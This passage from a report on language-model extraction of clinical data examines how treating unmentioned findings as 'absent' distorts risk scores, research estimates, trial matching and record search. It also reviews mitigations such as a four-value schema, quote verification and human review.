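The 69% can't show how many real patients the rule would put in the wrong category, because nobody knows the true values of the missing inputs in these reports. The only answers available for comparison are the benchmark's own, and those already count unmentioned yes-or-no findings as false, so most of the mismatches probably have other causes. For HEART, Haiku and the benchmark agreed on only 73% of the inputs, perhaps because the annotators inferred values that Haiku left unknown. For Cockcroft-Gault, Vera Zúñiga's code reproduced only 51% of the benchmark's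 answers even with the benchmark's own inputs, because the two used different body weights.

### Whether models notice that a note is incomplete

In the synthetic trial, code decided whether the facts were enough to determine the category. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can make that judgment themselves. A physician wrote 94 cases based on 16 clinical scores, and each model had to answer "met", "not met" or "unable to determine". The team tested each model only on the scores it could explain correctly.

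One of the scores is CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for a previous stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75. Two or more points mean high risk, so a patient with a previous stroke is at high risk even if the note omits everything else. If the note gives only high blood pressure and doesn't mention diabetes, the patient may or may not be at high risk. In general, if S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest scores consistent with the note, the note is enough to determine whether the score reaches a threshold T when S_min ≥ T or S_max < T.

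With complete information, all eight models were right at least 93% of the time. The next table shows how four of them did on incomplete cases, first with a plain prompt and then with a prompt to reason step by step and answer only if very confident.

| Model | Settled cases, plain | Settled cases, cautious | Open cases, plain | Open cases, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
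| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 recognised only about one in nine open cases. Watanabe and colleagues examined 125 wrong answers from a step-by-step prompt without the warning. In 102 (81.6%), the model had filled in missing information with a plausible value, typically by treating an unmentioned finding as absent. This shows that models can treat missing information as normal without being told to.

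The team concludes that a model that answers too early less often will inevitably decline more often when it should answer. Llama 4 Maverick showed this trade-off, but the other three models in the table improved on open cases without getting worse on settled ones. These models are also older, and the test included few cases. Claude Opus 5.5 answered too early for only 0.2% of patients in Vera Zúñiga's trial, though it could ask questions and run a calculator, which the models in this test couldn't.

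### How much of this would reach a patient

About half the missing inputs in the synthetic trial couldn't have changed the decision, so many false denials would not harm the patient. The rule that treats missing inputs as normal assigned a category too early, while those inputs could still have changed it, for 40.0% of patients. It under-triaged 8.5% of patients, so roughly four out of five early assignments were right. These results weaken the claim that any single false "absent" is dangerous, but they don't reduce the 8.5%, which already excludes the harmless cases.

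The trial may still overstate the problem, because the program omitted normal and abnormal values equally often. Doctors are more likely to write down abnormal results than normal ones, so if a doctor ordered a troponin test but the result is missing, it is more likely to be normal than it was in the trial.

A doctor may also notice the mistake. The person who looks up a HEART score is often the one treating the patient and will probably know that the troponin result isn't back. No doctor reviewed the final category in Vera Zúñiga's trial, so the 8.5% is the software's error rate, not the error rate in the care patients would receive. But rereading the note is a weaker safeguard than knowing the patient, because to catch a false "absent" the reader has to notice that something is missing from the text and then doubt a value that looks complete. Watanabe and colleagues worry most about trainees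 and patients, who may not know which information a score needs.

Neither study compared the software with doctors doing the same task. Watanabe and colleagues assumed that a doctor would get every case right, because the rules are deterministic. But busy doctors probably also count some unmentioned risk factors as zero, in which case the software would be making a mistake that doctors already make.

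Assuming the highest risk can also lead to wrong decisions. When the less helpful doctor couldn't supply an answer, the bounds method could assign the patient to the highest-risk category still possible. It then over-triaged 9.6% to 12.9% of patients, roughly as many as the missing-is-normal rule under-triaged. Vera Zúñiga calls this "the safe direction", which is usually true for chest pain. It is less clear for the Cockcroft-Gault estimate of kidney function, because assuming the worst function could lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug the patient needs.

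The right choice depends on how the two mistakes compare. Let p be the chance that the patient belongs in the higher category, and suppose that under-triage is k times as bad as over-triage. Assuming the worst is then better if

k > (1 − p) / p

For the patient with 2 documented HEART points, p is 10%, so under-triage would have to be more than nine times as bad as over-triage. With 3 documented points, p is 25%, and it would have to be more than three times as bad. This choice arises only when nobody can supply the missing fact. When a doctor could answer questions, the bounds method needed less than one question per patient on average and under-triaged almost nobody.

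### Limits of the trial and evidence of actual harm

One author conducted the trial and also reviewed the assumptions about how common each finding is. The synthetic notes were tidier than real ones, and one Claude model wrote them for another to read. A small comparison with notes written by Qwen suggested that reading notes from another Claude model gave Haiku an advantage of about three percentage points. On a messier version of the notes, with typos and copied text, the bounds method with Haiku still got 98.6% of categories right. The program chose each patient's characteristics independently, which produced 12 implausible HEART patients, but leaving them out barely changed the results.

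The comparison between methods is more reliable than the exact rates, because all the methods were tested on the same patients with the same simulated doctor. The direction of the error is the most reliable result, since it follows from how these scores add up points. The 8.5% figure depends on the chosen calculators, the share of missing inputs, and the assumption that doctors omit normal and abnormal findings equally often.

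None of these studies documents harm to a patient from a false "absent". The 1,200 patients in the trial and those in ClinDet-Bench were invented, and the benchmark studies compared answers without following anyone's treatment. The studies show how such an error could lead to the wrong decision, but not how often it has done so in a hospital. An actual case would be hard to recognise, because the database would show a complete set of inputs and a correctly calculated score.

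## How wrong statuses distort datasets, research and record search

Researchers who count thousands of patients have never met them and see only the fields in their records, so they are less likely than a treating doctor to notice when a field is wrong.

### Three estimates from the same 1,000 notes

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of a clinic's patients have night sweats. An extraction system reads 1,000 notes, one per patient, and makes no mistakes. The doctor recorded night sweats in 300 notes, ruled them out in 200, and wrote nothing about them in 500.

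| What the researcher does with the 500 silent notes | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as absent | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Drops them | 300 / 500 | 60% |
| Counts them as present | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |

If s is the share of the 500 patients with no mention of night sweats in their notes who do have them, the true share among all the patients is 0.3 + 0.5s. Counting these patients as not having night sweats assumes that s is 0. Leaving them out assumes that s is 0.6, the same as among the patients whose doctors mentioned the symptom. The notes don't show which assumption is closer, so from the notes alone the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. More notes in the same proportions would give the same range.

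The researcher could narrow the range by phoning a random sample of the 500 patients. If 10 out of 100 had night sweats, s would be about 0.1 and the estimate about 35%. But this requires knowing which patients to phone. If the system had recorded silence as absence, the researcher would see 300 patients with night sweats and 700 without, and report 30% with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

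### When sicker patients have fuller records

Doctors don't leave things out at random. *Promises and pitfalls of electronic health record analysis* points out that family doctors are less likely to run routine tests on people who seem healthy. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared the records of healthier and sicker patients among 10,000 who had received anaesthesia. Anaesthetists grade patients by how ill they are, from class 1 (healthy) upwards. Patients in class 4, who have a severe, life-threatening disease, had lab results on 5 times as many days as those in class 1 and medication orders on almost 7 times as many.

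In a hypothetical study, 60% of 1,000 sicker patients have night sweats, as do 20% of 1,000 healthier ones. Within each group, doctors are equally likely to mention the symptom whether or not the patient has it.

| | Truth | Doctors mention it for 70% of both groups | Doctors mention it for 90% of sicker and 50% of healthier patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients, silence counted as absent | 60% | 42% | 54% |
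| Healthier patients, silence counted as absent | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Ratio between the groups | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Everyone, silence counted as absent | 40% | 28% | 32% |
| Everyone, silent notes dropped | 40% | 40% | 46% |

When doctors document sicker and less sick patients equally well, counting unmentioned symptoms as absent lowers both groups' figures by the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays correct. When doctors document sicker patients more fully, the symptom seems 5.4 times as common in that group instead of 3 times. This error grows as the gap in documentation widens, even though the overall figure happens to become slightly more accurate.

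Dropping the notes that don't mention the finding gives the right answer within each group, but the overall figure is too high because sicker patients now make up 900 of the remaining 1,400. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* warns that choosing patients with complete data tends to select less healthy people.

The sickest patients sometimes have the least information in their records. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) describes an attempt to repeat a 1997 study that sorted pneumonia patients into five classes, from healthiest to most severely ill. The team used records from a New York hospital and software to code the notes. Patients under 50 with no other illnesses and no worrying examination findings went into the healthiest class. Across the 18,715 cases, that class had almost twice the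 death rate of the next healthiest class.

Some of these patients had arrived with severe pneumonia and died in the emergency department, where staff had spent little time writing down symptoms. Their records contained few findings, so the program classed them as healthy. The sample also included many patients who didn't have pneumonia. The team then required a pneumonia diagnosis code and, for inpatients, a discharge summary, which removed patients who had died on arrival. The death rates now matched the 1997 study closely, but only 1,935 cases remained. Hripcsak and colleagues note that without the earlier study for comparison, it would have been hard to tell whether the results were trustworthy.

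### Extraction errors in survival studies

Many researchers now buy data extracted by someone else's AI. The seller checks a sample against human answers but usually gives buyers only summary scores, such as sensitivity and specificity. Sondhi (2026), in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, worked out how extraction errors affect a Cox model, the standard method for studying how long patients live. It estimates hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 for a finding means that, at any given time, patients with it die at twice the rate of those without it.

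For a single yes-or-no finding, Sondhi's correction reduces to

β ≈ β* / B

Here β* is the logarithm of the hazard ratio in the extracted data and β is the corrected value. B is the share of patients recorded as "present" who have the finding, minus the share of those recorded as "absent" who have it. With perfect extraction, B is 1 and β equals β*.

Suppose 100 of the 500 patients whose notes don't mention night sweats do have them, and the software records all 500 as "absent". Everyone recorded as "present" has the symptom, but so do 100 of the 700 recorded as "absent", or 14%. B is therefore 0.86, and a true hazard ratio of 2 would appear as about 1.8, making the symptom look less dangerous than it is.

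The usual accuracy scores aren't enough to make this correction. Sondhi shows that two systems with the same recall, precision and F1 can bias a study by different amounts, because most studies include several findings. Suppose two systems each miss 10% of smokers, one at random and the other mostly among patients with lung disease. Their scores for smoking could be identical, but the second system's errors would also distort the estimated effect of lung disease. Sondhi's full method replaces B with a table of such relationships between all the findings, which the seller would have to publish.

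The correction worked well on simulated data, but it has limits that matter when notes don't mention a finding. It assumes that extraction errors are unrelated to survival once the true value is known. If patients who die quickly have emptier records, as in New York, treating unmentioned findings as absent breaks that assumption. The correction also measures errors against the seller's human answers. If the people who wrote those answers also counted unmentioned findings as absent, B would be 1 and the formula would correct nothing. The method is least exact for yes-or-no fields, which include most findings.

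Errors can also affect the outcome a study measures. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) considers a study of whether a treatment causes a side effect, in which a language model detects the side effect in patients' notes. The estimate will be biased unless the model makes errors equally often in treated and untreated patients, and in patients who did and didn't have the side effect. Different models make different errors, so the result can depend on which model the researchers choose.

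Models can also wrongly mark findings as present. In April 2026, Vanderbilt Health reported on a test of three OpenAI models, which looked for side effects of cancer immunotherapy in the notes of 442 patients. The best of them, GPT-4o, reached F1 scores of only 56% to 66%, and the models tended to report side effects that patients hadn't had. The prompt's list of dozens of possible side effects may have made this more likely. A drug studied this way could look more harmful than it is, though newer models may do better.

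### Matching patients to clinical trials

A clinical trial accepts patients who meet all of its inclusion criteria and none of its exclusion criteria. If a patient's record doesn't mention a criterion, somebody should ask the patient, order a test or look for another record. If the patient fails the criterion, nobody needs to do anything more. Software that treats silence as absence makes opposite mistakes on the two kinds of criterion:

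| Criterion | Record | Right next step | Result if silence means "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: patient has asthma | nothing about asthma | find out | rejects a patient who may qualify |
| Exclusion: patient has had a stroke | nothing about strokes | find out | accepts a patient who may be at risk |

*A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) defines matching with criteria that a patient either matches or doesn't, which doesn't allow for the right next step when the record leaves a criterion unmentioned. If software follows this definition and scores an unmentioned criterion as a non-match, it makes both errors in the table.

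Other teams keep a separate answer for missing information. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) uses the label "INSUFFICIENT", which describes the evidence in the record, not the model's confidence. The system in *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (2025) separates "Not Eligible" from "Need More Information" and recommends follow-up tests or questions.

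*Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline* (Callies, Bodinier and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a system of this kind in use, made by the trial-recruitment software company Inato. The system finds the relevant pages of a patient's record and has o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer "eligible", "not eligible" or "insufficient information" for each criterion. Staff at 30 American research sites then confirmed or corrected the answers. The study covered 485 patients, 36 trials and 7,021 patient-criterion pairs. For 1,999 of these pairs (28%), the right answer was "insufficient information".

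The system was right 87% of the time on real records, compared with 93% on a public test where experts had marked every criterion as met or not met. In more than 80% of its errors on the real records, it had judged the patient ineligible. Callies and colleagues suggest that staff were reluctant to exclude anyone without checking further. If so, some of the judgments counted as errors may have been correct readings of the record. The team also inferred some of the correct answers from whether staff kept the patient on the list, so a correct "not eligible" could be marked wrong if staff kept the patient for another check. The published breakdowns by type of criterion don't quite match the overall results either, so the direction of the errors is more reliable than the exact rates.

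Staff took about 9 minutes on average to review a patient with the tool. An older study found that manual review took 50 minutes, but on different patients.

A recruiter also needs a rule for combining the answers, and Callies and colleagues found none that worked well enough. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) compared four rules for TrialGPT, another matching system. A permissive rule, which rejects a patient only if the system finds that they fail a criterion, did best, ahead of one that required confirmation of every inclusion criterion. The permissive rule suits a shortlist that people will check, but it would be unsafe for enrolling patients because it lets through anyone whose record doesn't mention a reason for exclusion.

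### Searching one patient's record

Hospitals also use language models to answer questions about a patient, such as "Does she still have pneumonia?" The software usually searches the record for relevant passages or facts and gives them to the model. If the software stores "pneumonia" without a status, the model can't tell whether the doctor diagnosed pneumonia or ruled it out. OMOP's main diagnosis table avoids this by leaving out denied conditions, but then a search can't find the denial.

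*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) tested whether keeping the status helps, using 400 questions about 43 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of American hospital records. Stinard built a knowledge graph, or network of linked facts, for each patient and labelled every fact with a status and a time. Of 3,943 clinical facts, 618 (15.7%) were not plainly present, including 442 absent, 94 possible and 71 past conditions. A system that treats every fact as present can therefore give the right status for at most 84.3% of them. This limit applies only to labelling facts, not to answering questions. It also excludes unspecified findings, because a finding that nobody mentioned is not in the graph.

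Claude Opus 4.6 then answered the questions with different kinds of help:

| What the model received | Answers scored as correct |
|---|---|
| The question only | 21.8% |
| Passages from a word search | 52.0% |
| Passages and facts without a status | 50.0% |
| Passages and facts with status and time | 46.2% |
| The same, with the search matched to the type of question | 60.2% |
| All of the patient's notes | 59.2% |

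Adding status and time slightly lowered the overall score, though the drop could be due to chance. But accuracy on questions about denied findings rose from 66% to 89%, while accuracy on questions about the order of events fell from 55% to 10%. On the questions about order, the model tended to list the statuses instead of working out what had happened first.

Stinard then matched the search to the type of question. For questions about the patient's current condition, the program kept only current facts, and for questions about changes, it compared one hospital stay with the next. This raised the overall score to 60.2% when the program guessed the question type from keywords, and to 68.5% when the benchmark supplied it. The 60.2% score was only one point higher than the score from giving the model all the notes.

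Even these differences are uncertain, because the scoring program mostly looks for keywords. If the right answer is that a disease is "currently active", the program marks "not found in current records" as correct because it contains the word "current". The program agreed with a physician on only 54% of answers.

Two outside physicians also rated answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had produced them. Both approved 23 of the full system's answers and 12 of those from the model alone, a gain of 22 percentage points. The gain was 30 points in the senior physician's ratings but only 2 in those of the other physician, who was still in training. The model alone had no access to the patient's record, so most of the gain may come simply from having the record. The physicians didn't compare the full system with an ordinary search, which would have been a better test of whether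 status matters. Stinard is the founder of a start-up that may use the technology.

Software had generated the benchmark's answer key from the same notes. Stinard, an emergency physician, checked the answers to 120 questions and found 56% of them defective, and the outside physicians found even more faults. The benchmark was meant to test how systems handle status, yet the most common cause of defects in its own answers was a wrong status. The software had marked heart failure as resolved where a note said "history of heart failure", though doctors often write this about a chronic disease. It had also marked edema as possible where a note said "edema, likely due to noncompliance", though the doctor was sure of the swelling and unsure only of its cause.

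### Training data that tolerates the errors

The best evidence that wrong statuses can be harmless comes from the GreenRFM project. Its labels for abdominal CT reports agreed poorly with the official ones when all three values were counted, and its "uncertain" label covered both hedged and unmentioned findings. Li and colleagues deliberately added errors to the labels, trained an image model on them and tested it against labels without the added errors. The model first learned from the labels, then learned to match scans with reports.

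| Change to the training labels | AUC after stage one | AUC after stage two |
|---|---|---|
| None (uncertain labels left out) | 0.856 | 0.835 |
| Every uncertain label becomes absent | 0.828 | 0.825 |
| Every uncertain label becomes present | 0.785 | 0.797 |
| 20% of definite labels flipped | 0.795 | 0.810 |
| 40% of definite labels flipped | 0.529 | 0.775 |
| All definite labels flipped | 0.135 | 0.826 |

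Changing every uncertain label to absent lowered the AUC by only 0.028 after the first stage. Randomly flipping 40% of the definite labels brought the AUC close to 0.5, the score for guessing. Most of the uncertain labels probably belonged to findings that the radiologist hadn't mentioned. Any given finding is absent in most patients, so "absent" was usually correct even when the radiologist hadn't reported it.

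Random flips do far more damage when a finding is rare. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a finding, flipping 40% of the labels leaves 60 correct "present" labels and adds 360 false ones. Flipping every label does less lasting damage because the model still learns to separate the two groups, but with their labels reversed. The second stage, which uses the reports, seems to correct this reversal.

In a separate comparison of five ways to handle uncertain labels, counting them as absent, at 30% of the normal weight, worked best, with an AUC of 0.871. Leaving them out gave 0.863, a difference that could be due to chance. Kreutzer and colleagues' experiment with limb X-rays likewise found no significant difference between two ways of relabelling uncertain findings.

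In a similar example, *Dementia-R1* (2026) used a language model to extract scores on three dementia scales from clinical notes, then used the scores to train a second model to predict how patients' dementia would develop. A clinician checked 600 extracted values and found 98.5% correct. Extraction error rates far above 1.5% had little effect on the predictions.

### Why the same error matters more in one patient's record

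False "absent" labels can lower an image model's predictions without changing its AUC. Let p be the chance that a scan shows a finding, and suppose that radiologists mention the finding in a fixed share c of the patients who have it. If unmentioned findings are labelled absent, the model learns to predict c × p instead of p. With c at 0.8, a scan with a 50% chance of showing the finding gets a prediction of 40%, and one with a 10% chance gets 8%. Every prediction is too low, but the scans stay in the same order, and AUC depends only on that order.

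A researcher who used the same labels to estimate how common the finding is would also get a figure 20% too low. If radiologists mention the finding more often in sicker patients, c is no longer fixed, and the model may rank a sicker patient above a healthier one who is just as likely to have the finding. AUC measured on labels with the same bias wouldn't reveal this, so it matters that Li and colleagues used undamaged test labels.

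Correct labels can outweigh a wrong one when a model is trained, but not when a doctor looks up a single patient's record. Suppose software reads 10,000 notes that don't mention penicillin and records "no penicillin allergy" for every patient, although 500 of them are allergic. A model trained on those labels would still have 9,500 correct examples, but a doctor who looked up the allergy for any of the 500 would get the wrong answer. A hospital that builds a table to train a model and later lets doctors search it would therefore expose patients to errors that had done little harm in training.

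## What reduces these errors

Changing the schema is the easiest way to prevent false denials. It takes a few minutes per field and adds almost nothing to the running cost.

### A field with a value for silence

A developer in a hurry might define the pneumothorax field like this:

```
pneumothorax:
  type: boolean
  description: Does the patient have a pneumothorax?
```

A definition that keeps the four statuses apart is longer:

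```
pneumothorax:
  status:
    values: [unspecified, present, absent, uncertain]
    description: >
      What the report states about pneumothorax on this examination.
      present: the radiologist reports one, of any size.
      absent: the radiologist rules one out, by name or in a
        statement that could not be true if there were one.
      uncertain: the radiologist mentions one but leaves the
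        question open, or could not assess it.
      unspecified: nothing in the report bears on the question.
      Silence is never "absent", even if the rest is normal.
      "Lungs are clear" does not rule out a pneumothorax.
  quote:
    description: >
      The exact words that support the status.
      Leave empty if the status is unspecified.
```

Under the first definition, the field describes the patient, so "false" is a sensible guess for anyone whose report looks normal, whereas under the second it records only what the text says. "Unspecified" is listed first because some prompts make the first permitted value the default. The line about clear lungs specifies how to code one implied denial. Another hospital could choose the opposite coding, as long as it writes the decision down.

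In Usman's experiment, an "insufficient evidence" value stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing reactions, but the small models still invented them. Murin's three prompts disagreed mostly over "no" and "not documented", although all three defined what to record when a summary didn't mention a finding. Rewriting the prompt that disagreed most with the others helped, and the improvement doesn't seem limited to the summaries used for the rewrite. When Murin ran the final prompts once on 150 new discharge summaries, the median kappa between prompts was 0.70, the same as on the earlier summaries.

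A finding should be labeled "unspecified" only if the whole document doesn't mention it. Software often splits a long record into pieces and runs the model on each one, as the tool built by Sivaraman and colleagues does. The model should output nothing for a piece that contains nothing relevant. Ordinary code can then assign "unspecified" if the model finds nothing in any piece.

### Requiring the exact words

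The quote in the second definition lets software check each answer. It searches the report for the quoted words and changes the status to "unspecified" if it can't find them, as Vera Zúñiga's program does. The next table applies this check to possible answers about the invented chest X-ray report ("Heart size normal. No pleural effusion. Patchy opacity at the right base, possibly pneumonia.").

| Model's answer | Model's quote | Result of the check | Final status |
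|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax absent | "No pneumothorax" | rejected | unspecified (right) |
| Pneumothorax absent | "No pleural effusion" | accepted | absent (wrong) |
| Pneumonia present | "possibly pneumonia" | accepted | present (wrong) |
| Cardiomegaly absent | "Heart size normal" | accepted | absent (right) |
| Pleural effusion unspecified | none | nothing to check | unspecified (wrong) |

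Checking that the model's quote appears in the report catches an invented denial if the model also had to invent the quote, but it misses cases where the model quotes the report correctly and misreads it.

Models seem to misread notes much more often than they invent quotes. In *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B searched 578 notes from a Dallas health system for six warning symptoms of bowel cancer and a family history of the disease. A program that combined text matching with a second check by the model flagged 367 of the 4,033 answers. It flagged 8 because it couldn't trace the quote to the note, 46 because the quote matched the note only weakly, and 222 because the passage didn't support the answer. In one of those 222, the model had recorded abdominal pain but accurately quoted a sentence about bright red blood after a bowel movement.

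Those 222 flags mark possible errors, and the program kept the original answer in most of the 367 flagged cases. Overall, the checks raised precision from 0.764 to 0.849 and left recall almost unchanged, at 0.702. They corrected 98 answers but introduced errors into 35 that had been right.

A quote therefore needs two checks. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests answers to clinical questions, distinguishes whether a quote appears word for word in the source from whether it fully supports the claim. Code can do the first check, but the second needs a person or another model. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a clinician found that the quote supported the extracted fact in all ten cases sampled. Ten cases can't show much, since a system whose quotes were adequate only 75% of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. The sample also contained no facts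 that the system's own audit had rejected.

A model asked for the shortest possible quote can cut off the words that mark a finding as absent or uncertain. For example, it can take "pleural effusion" from "No pleural effusion", which is an exact quotation but loses the negation. Storing the whole sentence beside the quote preserves those words.

Implied denials complicate the check. If the code also requires the quote to contain the finding's name, it will reject "Heart size normal" as evidence against cardiomegaly. If it doesn't, the model can quote "Lungs are clear" as evidence against almost any chest finding. As a compromise, a clinician could list the general statements that count as denials for each field. The code would accept those and flag any other quote that doesn't name the finding for a person to review.

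### Making invented quotes impossible

Software can also prevent the model from inventing quotes. *SIFTING* (Hess, van Veenendaal and colleagues, 2026) used a form of constrained decoding that lets the model continue a quote only with words that come next in the report. The system, from a team led by the Dutch company Axana, goes through a report sentence by sentence, marks each finding as positive, possible or negative, and links it to a phrase in the text.

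The team tested the system on 130 lung cancer reports. The task was to work out the T-stage, which grades a tumour by its size and how far it has grown into nearby tissue. A compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B got 68% of stages right with a single long prompt and 90% when used inside the system.

The quotes can't explain all of that gain, because the system also broke the job into small tasks, typically 126 per report. GPT-5 reached 92% with the single prompt, so a leading model could be accurate without the system, though its answers lacked guaranteed quotes. Six of the system's 12 errors occurred because it and the experts chose different nodules as the main tumour, which a genuine quote doesn't prevent.

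The method averaged 2.3 minutes per report on one graphics card. It also needs control over every word the model generates, so a hospital has to run an open-weight model itself.

### Searching before accepting a blank

Asking for a supporting quote won't catch the error in the last row of the table, because no quote can support "unspecified". A word search would help. If a model marks pleural effusion as unspecified but the report contains the word "effusion", the answer is suspect.

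Hooman and colleagues built a similar search to check "no" answers. Before the program accepts one, it searches the note for the symptom's name, synonyms and abbreviations, then checks whether any mention affirms the symptom. This flagged 189 answers, but recall didn't rise. Finding a mention was evidently easier than getting an 8-billion-parameter model to change its answer correctly.

The study's form offered only "yes" and "no", so its results can't show whether the search helps to separate symptoms the patient denied from symptoms the text doesn't mention. When the model corrected an answer to "yes" but couldn't supply a quote, the program changed the answer to "no". With a four-value field, "unspecified" would be the better fallback, because failure to supply a quote isn't evidence that the patient lacks the symptom.

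### Better models and explicit rules

In the GreenRFM audit of abdominal CT labels, switching from Doubao to Claude Opus 4.7 raised kappa on all three labels from 0.546 to 0.654, and adding six rules to the prompt raised it to 0.844.

The rules cover hedged findings, chronic or stable findings, the scope of a negation, the state of an organ after surgery, findings that have resolved or shrunk, and omissions. Under the last rule, the model should answer −1 if the report omits the finding. The original prompt already assigned −1 to a report that "lacks information", so this rule mostly made an existing instruction more explicit.

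Li and colleagues drew the rules from the same findings, so the last figure is probably too high for new reports. They also didn't try the rules with Doubao or test them one at a time.

The rule on hedges may account for much of the gain. Doubao had matched the radiologist on only 63.5% of the 96 findings in hedged sentences. In 21 of the 35 mismatches, it had answered −1 where the radiologist chose present or absent. The new rule is to count a hedged finding as present. This doesn't suit a hospital whose schema has an "uncertain" value, because "possibly pneumonia" would be recorded as pneumonia. The omission rule had little chance to affect the results, since every audited report contained a sentence that named the finding.

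Emphasizing important fields in the prompt improves accuracy much less than giving the model rules. In the endometriosis study, naming the seven most important fields raised accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Rules can also introduce errors. American notes often include a templated list of denied symptoms, which may contradict what the doctor wrote elsewhere. When Hooman and colleagues told the model to trust the doctor's own account in such cases, recall rose from 0.715 to 0.755, but precision fell from 0.706 to 0.625. The model recovered some symptoms that the template had wrongly denied but added a larger number of false ones, which measuring recall alone would not have shown.

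### How much a model's hesitation reveals

A language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability before it outputs one. If "absent" gets 55% and "unspecified" gets 40%, the margin is 15 points, much narrower than if they got 98% and 1%. Software can record this margin and send cases where it is small to a person.

*Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on CT reports about the heart's arteries. Llama 3.3 70B and outside radiologists graded the narrowing of each vessel on a six-step scale. The model's grade differed from the radiologists' on 110 of 1,077 vessels, nearly always by one step. Each standard-deviation decrease in the margin was associated with 4.15 times the odds of an error, after adjusting for the severity of the narrowing, the calcium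 in the arteries and the vessel.

The margin on its own had an AUC of 0.580, not much better than guessing. The less certain half of the answers contained 69 of the 110 errors, so a reviewer would have to check about 538 vessels to find those 69, when checking the same number at random would find about 55. The margin was more useful when added to other predictors. Severity, calcium and vessel together predicted errors with an AUC of 0.805, and the margin raised this to 0.862.

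The team also studied patients who later had invasive angiography, a more reliable test in which doctors inject dye into the arteries. The CT report and the angiogram differed about serious narrowing in 476 of 1,641 vessels. The margin barely helped here, raising the AUC from 0.618 to 0.625. The team also had a radiologist's grade for 42 of the 476 vessels, and Llama had extracted 38 of them correctly. For those 38, the CT report itself differed from the angiogram, which no check on extraction can reveal.

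The study graded narrowing, so it doesn't show whether the margin can help detect a false "absent". It can't if the schema has no value for unmentioned findings. A model that must choose between "present" and "absent" for an unmentioned pneumothorax may pick "absent" by a wide margin, because "present" is a much worse guess.

Hooman and colleagues tried a related measure on "no" answers. Of 571 that the model had been unsure about, 53 (9%) were wrong. About 6% of all its "no" answers were wrong (calculated from the published rates), so the measure did little to help find the errors. When the program tried to correct the 571 answers, it recovered 5 missed symptoms and added 35 false ones.

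Confidence scores also work poorly for hedged findings. Shetty and colleagues looked for a confidence threshold above which their models' answers would be reliable enough to accept. They found none for uncertain findings, so they decided to send everything with a predicted uncertain finding to an expert. That rule is sensible, but it can't help when the model records a hedged finding as definite.

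With strict thresholds, the software accepted 140 of 255 test items. The team estimates that this cut the experts' work from 510 minutes to 230, assuming two minutes per item. Two minutes is probably too long, because the items appear to be single sentences, not whole reports. The accepted items still contained errors, and their average match with the human labels was 0.92, compared with 0.77 for the rest.

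### What people should check

Li and colleagues suggest that software validate the endometriosis form's dates and numbers, since simple rules can catch most mistakes there, and that a person verify every categorical and free-text field. Because 157 of the 185 fields were categorical, people would still be checking most of the form.

A shorter list of values to check would start with the fields that determine an action, such as allergies or the inputs to a risk score. The bounds method shortens it further by identifying the missing inputs that could change the result. Within those fields, the first values to check are "absent" when the quote doesn't name the finding, and "unspecified" when the finding's name appears in the text.

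Checking doubtful answers takes time and often finds no error. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a study of clinical trial planning documents, two experts reviewed the 40 answers with the lowest confidence scores and confirmed 35 of them. They confirmed all 24 answers drawn at random, so the scores did help locate errors.

A low review rate can also be misleading. Hooman and colleagues' workflow sent only 61 of its 4,033 answers (1.5%) to a person for review. The published rates imply that about 300 of its final answers were wrong, including about 210 missed findings, so most errors never reached a reviewer.

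Reviewers may also accept plausible errors. A busy reviewer has little reason to open the report when a row reads "pneumothorax: absent" with a genuine quote beside it. Linking each value to its source helps, and the clinicians who worked with Sivaraman and colleagues valued jumping straight to the passage. But a link shows only the passage the model used. To catch a missed denial, the reviewer has to read the rest of the text, which is easy for a three-sentence X-ray report but impractical for a cancer patient with 200 documents.

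This risk isn't inevitable. When Chow and colleagues had pathologists label reports with and without a model's draft, the draft made little difference to their agreement. Those pathologists were creating a reference standard, though, so they probably read more carefully than someone clearing a backlog. A hospital could test its own reviewers by planting false denials and counting how many they catch.

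Spot checks help improve a prompt but can't produce an error rate. One clinician in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues checked five patients at a time, adjusted the prompt until the answers looked right, and then ran it on 100 patients. Because the prompt kept changing, the checks didn't measure the error rate of any one version.

To estimate how many "absent" values are false, a team can freeze the prompt, draw a random sample of those values and read the reports behind them. If the reviewers check n values and find none that are false, the true rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). Finding none in a sample of 300 would therefore suggest that fewer than 1% of the "absent" values are false.

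### Using a second model

Using a second model to check extracted data is cheaper than using a person, but the model can miss many errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in data they had extracted from published studies and asked a model to check it. The model approved nine out of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed 40 cells with swapped entries, and cited page numbers as the source for them.

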